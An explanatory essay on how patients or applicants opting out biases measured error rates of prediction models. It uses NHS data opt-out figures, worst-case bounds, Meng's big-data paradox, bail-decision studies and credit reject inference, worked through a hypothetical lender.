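Millions of patients have used England's national data opt-out, so it gives direct evidence about people who refuse the use of their data. It is only an analogy for opting out of a model's decision.

In May 2021 the government announced a central database of records from family doctors, and campaigners urged patients to opt out before it started. In *NHS national data opt-outs*, Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) used published counts to calculate that opt-outs rose by 1.34 million between the end of May and the end of June, from 2.77% to 4.97% of registered patients.

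| Patients | Opted out, end of May 2021 | Opted out, end of June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–9 | 1.25% | 1.38% |
| Aged 20–29 | 2.88% | 5.70% |
| Aged 30–39 | 3.15% | 6.37% |
| Aged 40–49 | 2.89% | 6.04% |
| Aged 50–59 | 2.80% | 5.82% |
| Aged 70–79 | 4.04% | 5.48% |
| Aged 90 and over | 2.53% | 2.77% |
| Female | 3.02% | 5.53% |
| Male | 2.51% | 4.41% |

At the end of May, people in their seventies were the most likely to have opted out, but a month later people in their thirties were. Patients aged 20 to 59 accounted for 58% of all opt-outs before the campaign grew and for 76% of the increase in June. Researchers who trained a model on confidential records that spring and retrained it in the summer would have lost a different mix of patients each time, even though neither the law nor the patients' health had changed. After that the opt-out rate changed little, from 5.39% in November 2021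 to 5.40% in January 2024.

Opt-out rates varied more by place than by age or sex. At the end of June, they ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham, so the training data for a model used in Oldham would have had far larger gaps than the national average. Tazare and colleagues found no clear relationship between a practice's opt-out rate and how poor its area was.

*The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* (Piel, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) reports different figures for the system that came before the national opt-out. Among hospital outpatients, 4.61% of Black patients had opted out, compared with 2.87% of white patients and 1.91% of Asian patients. Rates were lower in the most deprived areas, a pattern that had faded or disappeared by 2021.

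Some patients recorded as opted out may never have made a choice. Piel and colleagues found 24 practices in which more than half of the patients had opted out. A few practices with thousands of patients had rates above 90%, and the researchers doubted that all those patients had asked to opt out. Tazare and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that a small number of practices opted patients out by default. Those patients' characteristics reflect the practice they attend, so an analyst can't use them to learn who objects to sharing data.

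Researchers can check how patients who opt out differ by age, sex and place, because the health service publishes those figures. They can't see whether these patients were sicker, since the opt-out removes their diagnoses too. To show why this matters, Tazare and colleagues simulated a study of whether anxiety causes a rare cancer. Of the ten million simulated people, 10% had anxiety and 1% had the cancer, with no connection between the two. If only anxiety or only cancer affected opting out, the estimated connection stayed at zero but became less precise. If both did, a false connection could appear.

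A little algebra shows where it comes from. Researchers would measure the connection with an odds ratio, which is 1 when there is none. Write s for the share of each group that remains in the data. The odds ratio among those who remain is then

true odds ratio × (s with both conditions × s with neither) ÷ (s with anxiety only × s with cancer only).

Suppose 5% of people with neither condition opt out, and 20% of people with one or both. The odds ratio becomes (0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.80), or about 1.19. Anxious people now appear to have 19% higher odds of the cancer, although anxiety and the cancer are unrelated. If about 33% of people with both conditions opted out instead of 20%, there would be no distortion. The bias therefore depends on how many people in this small group opt out, which researchers can't see in the remaining data or infer from a low overall opt-out rate.

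A model that predicts cancer from records that include anxiety could learn from this false connection that anxiety is a risk factor. Losing patients at random does modest damage by comparison. In another of the paper's examples, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a change in the rate of a rare cancer would still have a 78% chance if a random 5% of patients opted out, and a 71% chance if a random 20% did.

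### Why consent forms are a poor guide

There is far more research on opt-in consent, where people must agree before researchers can use their records, than on opt-out. Figures from opt-in studies don't reliably predict who will opt out, because only opt-in excludes people who don't respond.

de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, reviewed 15 studies of consent to the reuse of health records. Thirteen studied opt-in, one studied opt-out, and one studied both. The average consent rate was 84% in the opt-in studies and 96.8% in the single opt-out study. The study with both procedures concerned Australian parents, whom researchers asked about linking their children's vaccination and hospital records. Only 21% consented when they had to opt in, while 95.6% remained when they had to opt out.

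In the opt-in group, 79% were missing, compared with 4.4% of the opt-out group. If the two groups of parents were otherwise alike, only about one in eighteen of the people missing under opt-in would have objected under opt-out. The rest had not agreed, perhaps because they never read the letter or meant to answer it later. A profile of the people missing under opt-in therefore mostly describes people who don't return forms.

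The two groups also seem to differ in income. In the opt-in studies, people who consented tended to be better educated and better off, and were more often men, so poorer people were more likely to be missing. In the NHS figures, opt-out rates were lower in deprived areas in 2017 and not clearly different in 2021. An analyst who used the opt-in studies to adjust for NHS opt-outs might give extra weight to poorer patients who were not underrepresented.

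The review suggests that opt-in generally distorts samples more than opt-out, but it includes too few opt-out studies to show what sort of person will refuse a particular use of their data. The high average under opt-in is also a reason not to assume that either procedure has a natural rate, since the studies varied widely in whom they asked and how.

### What to measure locally

Whether people who opt out are better or worse risks, younger or older, or mostly women depends on the setting, and some of these differences changed within the same health system in a month. An institution therefore can't assume which pattern it will see. Its own records are a better guide, provided it starts collecting the right counts before the first opt-out request arrives.

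A lender should calculate its opt-out rate as a share of the people who saw a clear notice. It should count refusals of the model's decision separately from refusals of the use of data, and exclude people who abandoned the application or turned down the loan from both counts. It should also record who registered each request, since some doctors' practices apparently opted out all their patients. A sudden rise at one branch may be due to a manager who encouraged opting out.

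The date of each opt-out is easy to record at the time but hard to reconstruct later. Tazare and colleagues divided each week's new opt-outs by the number of people who had not yet opted out, which shows a surge much sooner than a running total would. The lender should chart this weekly rate and mark on it any changes to its notice and news about its model. It also helps to know whether a person left before receiving a score, after a rejection, or after missing a payment, because someone who leaves after a rejection is reacting to what the model did, while someone who leaves at the start can only guess what it would do.

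The lender should then compare the recorded traits of people who left and people who stayed, both one at a time and in combination. The NHS released its counts by age, sex and region separately, so Tazare and colleagues couldn't tell whether groups such as young women in cities were especially likely to leave. In the lender example, the opt-out rate was 10% overall, but 5% in group A and 17.5% in group B. Any counts the lender keeps of erased records should also cover combinations of traits.

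People's reasons for opting out are the most useful of these measurements, but also the least reliable. A short optional question could ask whether the person wanted a faster answer, preferred to talk to someone, disliked the use of their data, or thought their file was wrong. Of these, mistakes in the file matter most to the measured error rate. Because the question is optional, the people who answer it may not be typical. Telephone interviews with a few people who left it blank would help, if they agree to talk.

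A lender that isn't yet legally required to offer an opt-out could learn more by copying the design of the Philippine experiment. It could offer the choice to a random half of applicants and use the model for everyone in the other half. Suppose it can observe outcomes for everyone the model scores, and the model's error rate is 12% in the half without a choice and 10% among the 90% of the other half who don't opt out. Then the model would have got about 30% of the opt-outs wrong, because (12% − 0.9 × 10%) ÷ 0.1 = 30%. The lender would learn this without scoring anyone who had refused. It would need many applicants, however, because with a 10% opt-out rate, if the 12% figure is off by half a percentage point, the estimate is off by five points.

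## How far measured error rates can be wrong

The lender with 10,000 applicants measured a 10% error rate among the 9,000 who didn't opt out, but the model would have got 12% of all 10,000 wrong. Each rate is correct for the group it covers, so the lender has to decide whose errors to count before it can work out how far off its measured rate is.

Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, recommend making this choice before running any test. They borrow the term "estimand" from clinical trials for an exact description of the quantity a test should estimate, including the population, the measure, and how the tester handles missing cases. In an earlier project of Binette's, annotators checked a system that works out which patents belong to the same inventor. They started from the system's output and fixed obvious errors, so the score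 compared the system with a corrected version of its own output. Binette and Reiter think the definition of the score should have included this, instead of leaving it to the caveats. By the same standard, the lender should report "a 10% error rate among applicants who did not opt out", not just "a 10% error rate".

### Whose errors to count

After opt-outs, most lenders will end up measuring the model's errors on the people it still decides for. Those people will supply the test data, and according to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026), a conventional validation study estimates how a finished model performs in the population that supplied the test data.

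*Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) gives a good argument for this target. A medical model's performance depends on the mix of patients and on how common the outcome is, so a result from one population is a poor guide to another. If a Manchester hospital wants to use a model that detects heart attacks, the model should be tested on that hospital's patients. A London hospital that adopts the same model needs a new test. Sperrin and colleagues would not call any model "validated" without saying for whom. On this view, the 1,000 applicants who chose a loan officer are like another hospital's patients. The model won't decide their cases, so its errors on them are hypothetical.

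If the lender chooses this target, opt-outs from the decision don't bias today's test. The result may still be a poor forecast of next year's if different people opt out by then. Opt-outs can also bias today's test when people refuse only the use of their data, because the model still decides their cases but the test leaves them out.

The second possible target is the model's error on everyone eligible. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) uses "generalisability" for extending results from a studied population to a larger one that contains it as a non-random subset. A lender needs this error rate if it plans to sell the model to a bank that offers no opt-out. But the best reason to measure it is that people may have left because of the model's mistakes, like the applicants with a namesake's debts in their files. A lender that looks only at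 those who stayed may never discover these mistakes.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticises economists who estimate a different quantity when they can't credibly estimate the one that matters for a policy. He compares them to the drunk who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. A lender does the same thing if it reports the error rate for people who haven't opted out only because it has their records. The criticism doesn't apply if the lender wants to know how the model treats its current users.

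The lender could also count the errors of the whole process, including the loan officers' errors. Liu and colleagues argue for judging a predictive system by the decisions and outcomes it leads to, because an accurate model may change nothing. In one experiment they cite, caseworkers had a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers but largely ignored it. Liu and colleagues also recommend comparing a system with what the organisation would do without it.

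If the loan officers misjudge 200 of the 1,000 applicants who opted out, the whole process makes 900 + 200 = 1,100 errors, or 11%, which is better than the 12% the model would have had alone. If they misjudge 400, the error rate is 13% and the opt-out has made the lender's decisions worse. The break-even point is 300, the number of these applicants the model would have misjudged. The model's 10% error rate is the same in all three cases, so no one can tell from it whether the opt-out helps. The error rate of the whole process is probably the most useful target for a regulator, but it is also the hardest to measure, because the lender never learns whether the applicants its officers rejected would have repaid.

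### Why the gap is two points

The error rate for everyone eligible is a weighted average. Write f for the share of people who stay, e(stay) for the model's error rate on them, and e(left) for the error rate it would have had on those who opted out. Then

e(eligible) = f × e(stay) + (1 − f) × e(left).

In the example this is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%. Subtracting e(stay) from both sides gives the size of the distortion:

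e(eligible) − e(stay) = (1 − f) × (e(left) − e(stay)).

Here the distortion is 0.1 × 20 points, or two points. The distortion is small if few people leave or if the model does about equally well on those who leave and those who stay. The lender knows how many people left, but not how well the model would have done on them.

### The worst case

The lender doesn't know e(left), but it must lie between 0% and 100%. If the model would have judged everyone who opted out correctly, its error rate on all eligible people is 0.9 × 10% = 9%. If it would have misjudged them all, the rate is 9% + 10% = 19%. The true rate lies between these bounds, and the gap between them always equals the share of eligible people who opted out.

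Manski published the formal version of this argument in 1989. In 1954, three statisticians had suggested something similar for surveys, but one of them, William Cochran, later decided the margins were too large to be useful. More data of the same kind would not narrow the margins. A lender with 100,000 applicants and 10,000 opt-outs would get the same limits of 9% and 19%.

The lender's measured 10% can be at most one point too high but up to nine points too low. The bounds are uneven in this way for any reasonably accurate model, because its error rate on the missing people can be much further above the measured rate than below it.

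Cochran's complaint is fair for opinion polls. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, examined a New York Times/Siena poll from the summer of 2024 that got responses from about 1.4% of the people the pollsters tried to reach. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, they put Trump's support at 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Opt-outs create much less uncertainty because most people usually stay in the data. At the 5.40% opt-out rate for English health records, the worst-case bounds on an error rate would be only 5.4 points apart.

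Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, still consider such bounds too loose to help practitioners. They calculated best and worst cases for several measures with 10%, 20% and 30% of outcomes missing. They instead propose estimating how likely each missing outcome is, using those probabilities to draw a complete set of outcomes at random, calculating the error rate, and repeating this many times. The resulting distribution shows which error rates are more plausible. In their experiments it was roughly right even when outcomes were missing not at random.

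Their method assumes that only the outcome is missing. When an applicant opts out of the decision, the score is missing too, and the lender may not be allowed to calculate it. The method also needs the probability of default among those who opted out, which the lender would have to estimate from those who stayed. If applicants opt out because they know something that isn't in the file, the distribution may be narrow and centered on the wrong value. It makes sense to report the distribution next to the bounds, but not instead of them.

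For some measures, the gap between the bounds is much larger than the opt-out share. In the first batch of 1,000 applicants, the model flagged 125 people, of whom 80 would default, giving a precision of 64%. Suppose another 100 people had opted out. If the lender knows that the model would have flagged 20 of them, the precision for all 1,100 lies between 80/145 and 100/145, or 55% and 69%. If the lender has no scores for them, the model might have flagged all 100, and precision could be from 80/225 to 180/225, or 36% to 80%, a gap of 44 points with only 9% of the people missing.

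The bounds also assume that each person counts as at most one error. If the lender measures mistakes in dollars, a few people with enormous loans could change the average by any amount. Binette and Reiter repeatedly drew random samples of 2,000 from 20,640 areas of California and used a standard test to compare two models that predict house prices. The test picked the worse model about 75% of the time, because the samples lacked a few unusual areas for which that model predicted prices of minus several million dollars. Nobody had opted out, so the example is only an analogy, but it shows that a few missing cases can make a comparison misleading when errors have no upper limit.

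### How assumptions narrow the bounds

To get a narrower range, the lender has to assume something about the people who left. Dominitz and Manski describe two such assumptions. The lender can set a lowest and highest value for e(left), or limit how far e(left) differs from e(stay). In both cases, the width of the new range is the opt-out share multiplied by the width of the remaining range for e(left). *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of this field, advises researchers to show how much each assumption contributes to the result.

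| What the lender assumes about the opt-outs | Error rate for everyone eligible |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% to 19% |
| The model would misjudge between 5% and 40% of them | 9.5% to 13% |
| The model does no better on them, and at most 25 points worse | 10% to 12.5% |
| The model's error rate on them is within 10 points of the measured rate | 9% to 11% |
| The model does equally well on them | 10% |

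The last two rows exclude the true value, 12%. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He thinks the assumption in the last row, a version of missing at random, is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. In the poll, Dominitz and Manski tried assuming that support for Trump was up to ten points lower among people who didn't respond. The estimate became 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points, and Trump's clear lead disappeared.

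A limit should come from evidence about the opt-outs. If the lender has offered the choice to a random half of its applicants, as suggested earlier, it has an estimate of e(left) and can set a limit somewhat above that estimate. Interviews with people who left can also help. For example, they may show that most of them simply wanted to talk to someone.

Knowing the age or region of the people who left doesn't narrow the worst-case bounds. Dominitz and Manski show that weighting can't help if the analyst knows nothing about how the missing people differ from the rest of their own group. Such traits are useful when they justify a tighter limit on the error rate for some of the missing people. Suppose the lender is confident that the model would have misjudged between 5% and 15% of the 300 people who left group A, but has no idea about the 700 who left group B. That adds between 15 and 745 errors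 to the 900 it has counted, so the range for the overall error rate becomes 9.2% to 16.5%.

Differences in opt-out rates between branches can also narrow the bounds. Suppose one branch puts the opt-out in small print. Only 3% of its applicants use it, and the measured error rate there is 11.5%. The worst-case bounds for that branch are 11.2% and 14.2%. If the lender can argue that its branches attract similar applicants, the true rate must fall within every branch's bounds, so the lender can use the narrower range everywhere. Manski illustrates this reasoning with patients of three clinicians. It works only if the branches are alike, and a regulator would not look favorably on an argument that relies on one branch hiding the opt-out.

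### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, expresses the same two-point gap in a way that shows how much the 9,000 records are worth. Pick one of the 10,000 applicants at random. Let R = 1 if the person stays and G = 1 if the model gets them wrong. The measured error rate is the average of RG divided by the average of R, which is 0.09 ÷ 0.9. Subtracting the average of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so

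measured rate − eligible rate = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between staying and being misjudged, and σ is the standard deviation of G. With an error rate of 12% among eligible people, σ is √(0.12 × 0.88), or about 0.325. The middle term is √(0.1/0.9), or about 0.333. Since the gap is −0.02, ρ must be about −0.18. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds whatever people's reasons for leaving.

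The error rate in a random sample of n of the 10,000 applicants typically misses the true rate by about σ/√n, which equals two points when n is about 260. So for estimating the overall error rate, the lender's 9,000 records are about as good as a random sample of 260.

The lender wouldn't guess this from its usual statistics. The standard 95% confidence interval for 9,000 records is about 9.4% to 10.6%, which excludes 12%. With ten times as many applicants and the same pattern of opt-outs, the interval would shrink to between 9.8% and 10.2%, but the gap would still be two points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about testing models on data that nobody sampled deliberately.

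Surveys provide real examples of a similar problem, although people who skip a survey haven't opted out of anything. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records. The larger survey had a median of 25,000 respondents and an average error of 37%, while the smaller, more carefully designed one had 2,700 respondents and an average error of 14%.

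The lender can't calculate ρ from its own records, because they include only people who stayed. Pollsters can calculate it after an election, when they learn the true result. From a large 2016 survey, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Trump and responding. Even with a correlation this small, an estimate based on answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400. Meng suggests using past values like this to test how far off a new estimate might be. A lender that ran the random-half experiment last year could do the same.

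### Improvement that isn't real

If opt-outs become more common, a model's measured error rate can fall even though the model hasn't changed. In the table below, the model would misjudge 1,200 of the 10,000 applicants if it assessed them all, however many opt out. Those 1,200 include 30% of the applicants who opt out.

| Opted out | Errors that leave with them | Errors the lender counts | Measured error rate | Worst-case bounds for everyone eligible |
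|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 12% | 12% |
| 500 | 150 | 1,050 | 11.1% | 10.5% to 15.5% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 900 | 10% | 9% to 19% |
| 1,500 | 450 | 750 | 8.8% | 7.5% to 22.5% |
| 2,000 | 600 | 600 | 7.5% | 6% to 26% |

The measured error rate falls by more than a third, but the bounds don't show that the model has improved, because every range in the last column includes 12%. The model does misjudge a smaller share of the people who stayed, but only because the people who left were those it was more likely to misjudge. If the people who leave are instead those it is least likely to misjudge, the measured rate rises.

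Opt-outs can rise quickly, as they did among English patients in June 2021. Tazare and colleagues warn that nobody can measure the resulting distortion with the remaining data. They are right, but the worst-case bounds still limit how large the distortion can be. These bounds are useful for common events and less useful for rare ones. If a disease affects 1% of the patients who stay and 5.4% of all patients have opted out, the true share could be anywhere from 0.9% to 6.3%.

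Meng's correlation is not a good way to monitor how people choose whether to opt out. In the table it goes from −0.13 with 500 opt-outs to −0.28 with 2,000, even though in each case the model would misjudge 30% of those who leave. *Big data, big problems* (2021) likewise warns, in the context of vaccination surveys, that a larger correlation needn't mean the selection process has changed. The correlation also doesn't capture other errors, such as a loan wrongly recorded as a default.

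Opt-outs can also lead a lender to keep the wrong model. Suppose it tests a challenger on the 9,000 people who stayed, and the challenger gets 11% wrong compared with the current model's 10%. If the challenger would have misjudged only 15% of the people who opted out, its error rate on all 10,000 would be 11.4%, lower than the current model's 12%. The test favored the current model because many of the people it would have misjudged had opted out.

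To avoid these mistakes, the lender should plot the opt-out share and the bounds next to the error rate. It should compare two versions of a model on the same people, although this still won't show which version is better for those who opted out.

### When only the outcome becomes rarer

Precision can change even if the model is just as good at recognising both kinds of applicant. Suppose it flags 80% of people who would default and 10% of people who would repay. Precision is then

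0.8 × d ÷ (0.8 × d + 0.1 × (1 − d)),

where d is the share who would default.

| Of 1,000 applicants | 20% would default | 10% would default |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Precision | 67% | 47% |
| Overall error rate | 12% | 11% |

Only the applicants have changed, but precision falls by 20 points while the overall error rate improves slightly. Someone who looked at only one of these numbers could conclude that the model had become much worse or a little better.

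Opt-outs can have this effect if people who would default are more likely to leave. Halving the default share would take an extreme pattern, such as 111 of the 200 future defaulters leaving and everyone else staying. If 100 people leave and half of them would have defaulted, the default share falls from 20% to 16.7% and precision falls from 67% to 62%. The new precision figure assumes the model still flags 80% of the future defaulters who stay and 10% of the others who stay. If people leave because they expect the model to flag them, those rates change as well.

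Binette and Reiter describe the same problem in software that groups photographs by person. Their full collection has 400 images of 40 people, with about 2.3 matching pairs for every 100 pairs that don't match. If a tester picks ten people at random and uses all their images, the ratio rises to 10 per 100. This biases the estimate of precision (the share of reported matches that are correct) but not the estimate of the share of true matches the software finds, and it can make the worse of two programs look better. In medicine, *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* cites a model from specialist hospitals that greatly overestimated risks in ordinary hospitals, where the outcome was less common.

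Populations change for many reasons besides opt-outs, so *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* recommends continued monitoring. A lender that tracks the default rate alongside precision can at least tell when a change in precision may have nothing to do with the model.

### When opt-outs are too few to matter

The lender doesn't always need to know the exact error rate. It often needs to know only whether the rate is above some limit. Suppose it would withdraw the model if the error rate for everyone eligible exceeded T, and it has measured a rate of m, which is below T. If q is the share who opted out, the worst possible rate is (1 − q) × m + q. This stays within the limit as long as

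q ≤ (T − m) ÷ (1 − m).

With a measured rate of 10% and a limit of 15%, opt-outs can't change the decision if they make up no more than 5.6% of applicants, whoever they are. To allow for chance, the lender can use the top of the measured rate's confidence interval, 10.6%, instead of 10%, which lowers the cut-off to about 4.9%.

Under the simpler cut-off of 5.6%, a model with these error rates, tested on English health records, would pass at the national opt-out rate of 5.40%. It would pass easily in Doncaster, where 2.31% had opted out in June 2021, but fail in Oldham, where 11.35% had. A model that passes overall could still fail for some groups of applicants, which matters for fairness audits. The rule works only for the overall error rate. For the false positive rate, q would have to be the share of good borrowers who left, which the lender doesn't know.

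The lender in the example fails the check because 10% of its applicants opted out. It can then calculate the break-even point, which is the error rate among those people above which the overall rate would exceed the limit. This is m + (T − m) ÷ q, or 10% + 5% ÷ 0.1 = 60%. The model would have to misjudge more than 600 of the 1,000 people who opted out, a rate more than six times that for everyone else. If interviews or an earlier experiment make that implausible, the lender can keep the model without knowing that the true figure is 300. If the limit were 11.5%, the break-even point would be only 25%, and the lender would need to learn much more about the people who opted out before deciding.

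## What lending and bail decisions show about unseen outcomes

So far, the example has assumed that the lender knows whether everyone the model scored would repay. A real lender learns this only about the people it lends to. Suppose the model approves 6,000 of the 9,000 applicants who did not opt out, and 480 of those borrowers default. The lender can count those 480 errors, but it can't tell how many of the 3,000 refused applicants would have repaid, or how the model would have done on the 1,000 who opted out.

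At best the model would have been right about all 4,000 of these people, and at worst wrong about all of them, so its error rate for everyone eligible lies between 4.8% (480 in 10,000) and 44.8% (4,480 in 10,000). Refusals account for 30 of the 40 percentage points between these bounds, and opt-outs for the other ten. A lender worried about opt-outs may well already be missing more outcomes because of refusals.

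Even for the 9,000 applicants the model did score, the lender can calculate very little.

| Measure, for the 9,000 who remain | Lowest possible | Highest possible | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rate among borrowers | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Error rate | 5.3% | 38.7% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 35.2% | 7.1% |
| False negative rate | 13.8% | 100% | 15.7% |
| Precision | 0% | 100% | 86% |

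The last column, which the lender can't see, is based on the earlier assumption that the model misjudges 900 of the 9,000. Under that assumption, 420 of the refused applicants would have repaid.

Researchers who study bail and credit have worked on the problem of unseen outcomes for decades. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes it to test data that come from the same decisions people are trying to improve. The studies below all concern people an institution turned down, so they are evidence about opt-outs only by analogy, and the analogy is better for some methods than for others.

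### Testing a stricter rule

A lender can test a stricter rule on its own records, but not a looser one. Suppose a stricter rule would have refused the 500 borrowers with the highest risk scores, and 200 of them defaulted. The rule would have prevented 200 errors and caused 300 new ones by refusing people who repaid. If the lender considers approving 500 of the people it refused, its records don't show whether they would have repaid.

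Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, built a test on this asymmetry, which they called contraction. It needs several decision-makers who differ in leniency and who receive similar cases. Imagine two judges who each get 1,000 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss a court date. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 84 do. To find out whether an algorithm would choose better than the strict judge, an analyst goes through these steps:

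1. Take only the lenient judge's cases. The analyst knows what happened to 900 of these defendants.
2. Have the algorithm rank the 900 by predicted risk, without looking at the outcomes.
3. Remove the riskiest 200, so that 700 remain, as many as the strict judge released.
4. Count the missed court dates among the 700. If 70 of the 200 people removed missed court, 65 are left.
5. Compare the result with the strict judge's. Here the algorithm has 65 missed court dates per 1,000 defendants and the strict judge has 84.

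The comparison is fair because all 700 people have known outcomes and the two judges' defendants were alike to begin with. If the lenient judge worked in a court with safer defendants, the algorithm would get credit for the difference.

Contraction also can't test a rule that would release more than 90% of defendants, because no judge in the example is that lenient. Nor is the algorithm applied to the 100 people the lenient judge detained. The analyst therefore tests a combination of the two, in which the judge removes 100 people and the algorithm removes 200 more. If the algorithm alone would have released many of the 100 people the judge detained, its true record could be better or worse than the test suggests. The result is also noisy when the most lenient judge has heard few cases.

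### Bail in New York

The best-known application, by largely the same team, is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). It uses records of arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013, including 758,027 cases in which a judge decided whether to release the defendant before trial. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. They released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained their algorithm on 443,751 cases, using the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, and tested it on another 110,938.

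Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those they released failed to appear. The judges may have judged the risk correctly and still thought jail was too harsh. But if so, stricter judges should differ from lenient ones mainly by detaining more of the riskiest people.

To check, the researchers compared judges who sat in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week, since the court roster assigned cases among them more or less at random. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. If the algorithm had chosen the same number of extra defendants to detain, missed court dates would have fallen by 20.1%. It could have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by detaining only 2.8 percentage points more defendants.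 All of the algorithm's extra detainees would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, compared with only a third of the judges' extra detainees.

These results rely on known outcomes. The paper's more famous figures don't entirely. If the algorithm ranked all defendants and the city released as many as before, missed court dates would fall by 24.7%. If the city kept missed court dates constant, it could detain about 42% fewer people. But an algorithm that ranks everyone will release some people the judges detained, and nobody knows what they would have done. The researchers gave them the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. (These are the working paper's figures, and some differ slightly from those in the 2018 journal article.)

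### What judges see and records omit

Kleinberg and colleagues explain the danger with an imaginary example. Judges can see gang tattoos that the records don't mention, and they never release a young defendant who has one. The researchers would then assign all detained young people the outcomes of young people without tattoos. If tattoos predict missed court dates, a rule that releases all young defendants would look much safer than it is.

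They first worked out how much of the gain depended on guesses. Most of it came from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose outcomes were therefore recorded. They then tried the most pessimistic assumption available, that everyone the most lenient judges had detained would have missed court. The algorithm still did better than the judges, though by much less than in the main simulation. The reduction in missed court dates was about 14%, which was 58% as large as before, and the reduction in detentions was about 19%, which was 44% as large.

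They also looked for signs that judges made good use of information missing from the records. They trained a second algorithm to predict what a typical judge would decide from the recorded facts, and used its predictions to set the order in which defendants were released. This did better than the real judges' decisions. Judges departed from their usual practice for reasons not in the file, perhaps a defendant's appearance or their own mood, and on average these departures made their decisions worse. An algorithm trained on people released by the most lenient judges also correctly predicted how people released by stricter judges would behave. If the lenient judges had been unusually good at spotting hidden risks, the algorithm should have underestimated the risk of people released by the stricter judges.

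This is fairly strong evidence that hidden information mattered little for most New York defendants. It is weaker for defendants whom no judge would release, because there are no outcomes to compare. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later reached a narrower conclusion, that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Many judges may therefore not make such mistakes.

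### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Contraction is less useful when a lender uses one scorecard for everybody, because there is no lenient officer to learn from. Lenders have instead tried to fill in the missing outcomes, a practice they call reject inference. The crudest version is to mark every refused applicant as a defaulter. Another is to fit a model to existing borrowers, use it to score the refused applicants, and label those whose predicted risk is above a cut-off as defaulters. In parcelling, the analyst assumes that refused applicants default more often than borrowers with the same score, and chooses by what factor.

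The statisticians David Hand and William Henley argued in 1993 that none of this is reliable unless the lender adds information from outside its records. If the scorecard made every decision from recorded features alone, a well-specified model can learn the right default rates from borrowers, as Goel and colleagues noted, so the invented labels add nothing. If loan officers overrode the scorecard because of something they didn't record, the lender can't tell from borrowers' records how much riskier the refused applicants are than their recorded features would predict. Parcelling adds something from outside the records, the analyst's factor, but the lender can't use its records to check whether that factor is right.

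In the early 2000s, Jonathan Crook and John Banasik tested reject inference with data from a lender that had accepted nearly all its applicants. Since they knew how almost all the applicants had repaid, they could treat the riskier ones as rejected, guess their outcomes, and compare the guesses with the actual repayment records. They found little room for improvement over a model trained only on accepted applicants. They also found that testing a model only on accepted applicants made it look better than it was. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues cite this second finding in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) as a reason to worry about testing as well as training.

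Kozodoi and colleagues tried a more careful form of reject inference, extending a method from *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019). They first discard the refused applicants who look least like any borrower, because their outcomes are too hard to guess, and those who look most like borrowers, because they add little. They then use a simple model to label only the remaining applicants whose outcomes it predicts with the most confidence, and deliberately add more defaulters than repayers. They train a more powerful model on the enlarged dataset and repeat the cycle until the estimated performance stops improving.

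The result could be checked properly because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused.

| Monedo applications | Number | Fell at least three months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in the usual way | 39,579 | 39% |
| Refused | 18,047 | Unknown |
| Approved at random | 1,967 | 66% |

Selection can't explain all of the difference between the 39% of accepted borrowers who fell behind and the 66% in the random sample, which Kozodoi and colleagues take as evidence of sampling bias. Even if all 18,047 refused applicants had fallen behind, the rate among all the ordinary applications would have been only 58%. The random sample must differ in some other way too, perhaps because it dates from a different period. This worst-case calculation, which also limits how much effect opt-outs can have, is a useful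 check on an experiment.

They called reject inference "a difficult problem with modest potential", but had more success with testing. Much as Dervovic and Cashmore did, they repeatedly assigned random outcomes to refused applicants, using default probabilities from an earlier scorecard. Each time, they measured the model's performance on borrowers and refused applicants together, then averaged the results. Their results suggested a profit gain of about 8% when a lender used this corrected test to decide how many applicants to accept. The method fails if the earlier scorecard was badly wrong about refused applicants, because the assigned outcomes depend on its probabilities.

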